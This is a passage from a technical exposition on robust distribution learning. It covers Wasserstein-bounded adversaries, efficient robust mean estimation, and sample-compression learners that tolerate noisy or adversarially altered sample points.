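| Sub-Gaussian (tails as thin as a Gaussian's) | √k · η √ln(1/η) | 0.021 | 0.11 |

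The first row is easy to reconstruct. One per cent of the probability can lie at distance 10 without pushing the variance above 1, and an adversary that deletes it moves the mean by about 0.1. In 25 dimensions the same mass can lie at distance 50, because its contribution to the variance spreads over 25 directions. Deleting it then shifts the distribution by about 0.5. The term ρ doesn't grow with k, since the budget limits the full length of each movement.

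*Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* (2023) gives a related bound for any space with a notion of distance. Suppose the average distance of a random point from some fixed centre is at most σ, and deleting a fraction η of the distribution changes this average by at most r. Then the deletion changes the distribution by at most 2r + 2ησ in Wasserstein distance. For N(0, 1) and η = 0.01, this bound is 0.058.

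The two budgets combine smoothly because a Wasserstein adversary can move only a few points far. If the average movement is 0.1, at most 1 per cent of the points can move by more than 10. Nietert and colleagues treat these points as additional outliers. The remaining movements are small enough that their squares are bounded too, which limits how much the variance can change.

Their best general learner is a minimum distance rule that nobody can compute in reasonable time. For the first row of the table, they also give an efficient algorithm:

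1. Find the directions in which the sample's variance is suspiciously large.
2. Give each point a score, its squared distance from the sample mean along those directions.
3. Remove points at random from among those with the highest scores, with probability proportional to the score.
4. Repeat until the total excess variance is small.

With enough data, the learner reaches an error of order √(kη) + ρ. For k above 2, the sampling error falls only as n^(−1/k), so at k = 10 the learner needs 1,024 times as much data to halve it. Most of this slowness is unavoidable even with clean data.

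Pittas and Pensia proved that an efficient algorithm can estimate the mean of a Gaussian with an error close to η + ρ, which at η = 0.01 and small ρ is several times smaller than √η + ρ. Nietert and colleagues had left open whether this was possible and suspected that it might be computationally hard. Many existing algorithms for outliers already achieve the smaller error if one parameter is changed.

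Those algorithms rely on the clean points having bounded variance, which a Wasserstein adversary can destroy. Pittas and Pensia show that a large subset of the points still has suitably bounded variance in every direction. It is easy to find such a subset for any one direction by leaving out the points that moved furthest along it. Finding a single subset that works for all directions is hard, and they use a minimax argument to do it.

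The theorem also covers a stronger adversary, which only has to keep its average movement along each direction to at most ρ. In 10,000 dimensions, for example, it can add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ to every coordinate. Each point then moves by about 100ρ in total but by only 0.8ρ on average along any one direction. The guarantee for the Gaussian-like case assumes that the clean data have a known covariance, scaled to 1 in every direction.

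### Classes that a few points can describe

When an adversary moves sample points, learning in TV error requires some structure in the class. *Robust Learnability of Sample-Compressible Distributions under Noisy or Adversarial Perturbations* uses sample compression, where a decoder must come within ε of the target given τ sample points and t extra bits. The example of C_g already showed that sample compression is not enough against a fixed removal budget.

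Two sample points are enough to describe a one-dimensional Gaussian approximately. A sample of order (1/ε) log(1/ε) probably contains one point close to μ − σ and another close to μ + σ. The decoder takes their midpoint as the mean and half their distance as the standard deviation. Because the right pair is unknown, the learner tries all pairs and chooses among the resulting Gaussians by hypothesis selection. With 1,000 points, that is about a million candidates.

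The paper considers two ways of altering the sample. In its noise model, every point receives independent noise from a known distribution. In its adversarial model, an adversary who sees the whole sample may alter s of the n points, moving each coordinate by at most C.

The learner handles the alterations by adding guesses about them to its list of candidates. It divides the possible range of movement into a fine grid and tries to undo every combination of grid steps. This works only if the decoder is stable, meaning that a small remaining error in the points causes only a small error in the output. For Gaussians, requiring the variance to stay above a fixed minimum ensures this.

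Without such a minimum, noise can make learning impossible. Suppose a Gaussian has standard deviation 0.000001 and the noise has standard deviation 1. To get a small TV error, the learner has to locate the mean to within about 0.000001, which takes around 10^12 noisy draws. Because the class contains even narrower Gaussians, no sample size works for all of it. The noise model also needs a condition that excludes densities with ever finer ripples.

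The adversarial model doesn't need the condition on ripples, because most points remain untouched. Up to logarithmic factors, a sample of order

m(ε) + s(τ + t)/ε² + ds²/ε²

is enough for an error of order ε in d dimensions, where m(ε) is the sample size that the compression scheme needs. The last term has two sources. To describe the corrections for s points with d coordinates each, the learner needs a number of bits proportional to ds, and hypothesis selection needs data in proportion to the number of bits. It also has to repeat the selection on 2s + 1 separate groups of points, since the adversary may have corrupted any s of them.

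At least s + 1 groups are clean, and their answers are all close to the target, so they are also close to one another. The learner looks for s + 1 answers that are close to one another. At least one of any s + 1 answers comes from a clean group, so all the answers the learner finds are near the target.

The size C of the movements enters only through a logarithm because a wider range requires more bits to name a grid point. If C becomes a million times larger, the learner needs about 20 more bits per coordinate.

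This guarantee is consistent with the theorem that adaptive adversaries can defeat every learner for some learnable classes. In that theorem the adversary controls a fixed fraction of the sample, whereas here the required sample size includes the term ds²/ε², so the corrupted fraction tends to zero as the number of corrupted points, s, grows. Suppose d = 1 and ε = 0.1, and ignore constants and logarithms. With 100 corrupted points the term is 1,000,000, so the adversary controls one point in 10,000. With 1,000 corrupted points it is 100,000,000, and the adversary controls one in 100,000.

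In C_g, a budget of this kind becomes harmless once the sample is large enough. With g(j) = j² and j = 10, a sample of 1,000,000 points contains about 10,000 copies of the identifying point. An adversary that can alter only 100 points can't erase them all, but one that can alter 2 per cent of the sample can change 20,000 points and erase every copy. It can still do so however large the sample becomes.

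The new guarantee is conservative for well-behaved classes. The median of a Gaussian sample withstands a fixed fraction of corrupted points, whereas this method tolerates only on the order of √n of them. But the method is more general and also covers mixtures of several Gaussians with a minimum variance and mixtures of uniform distributions on boxes with a minimum width.
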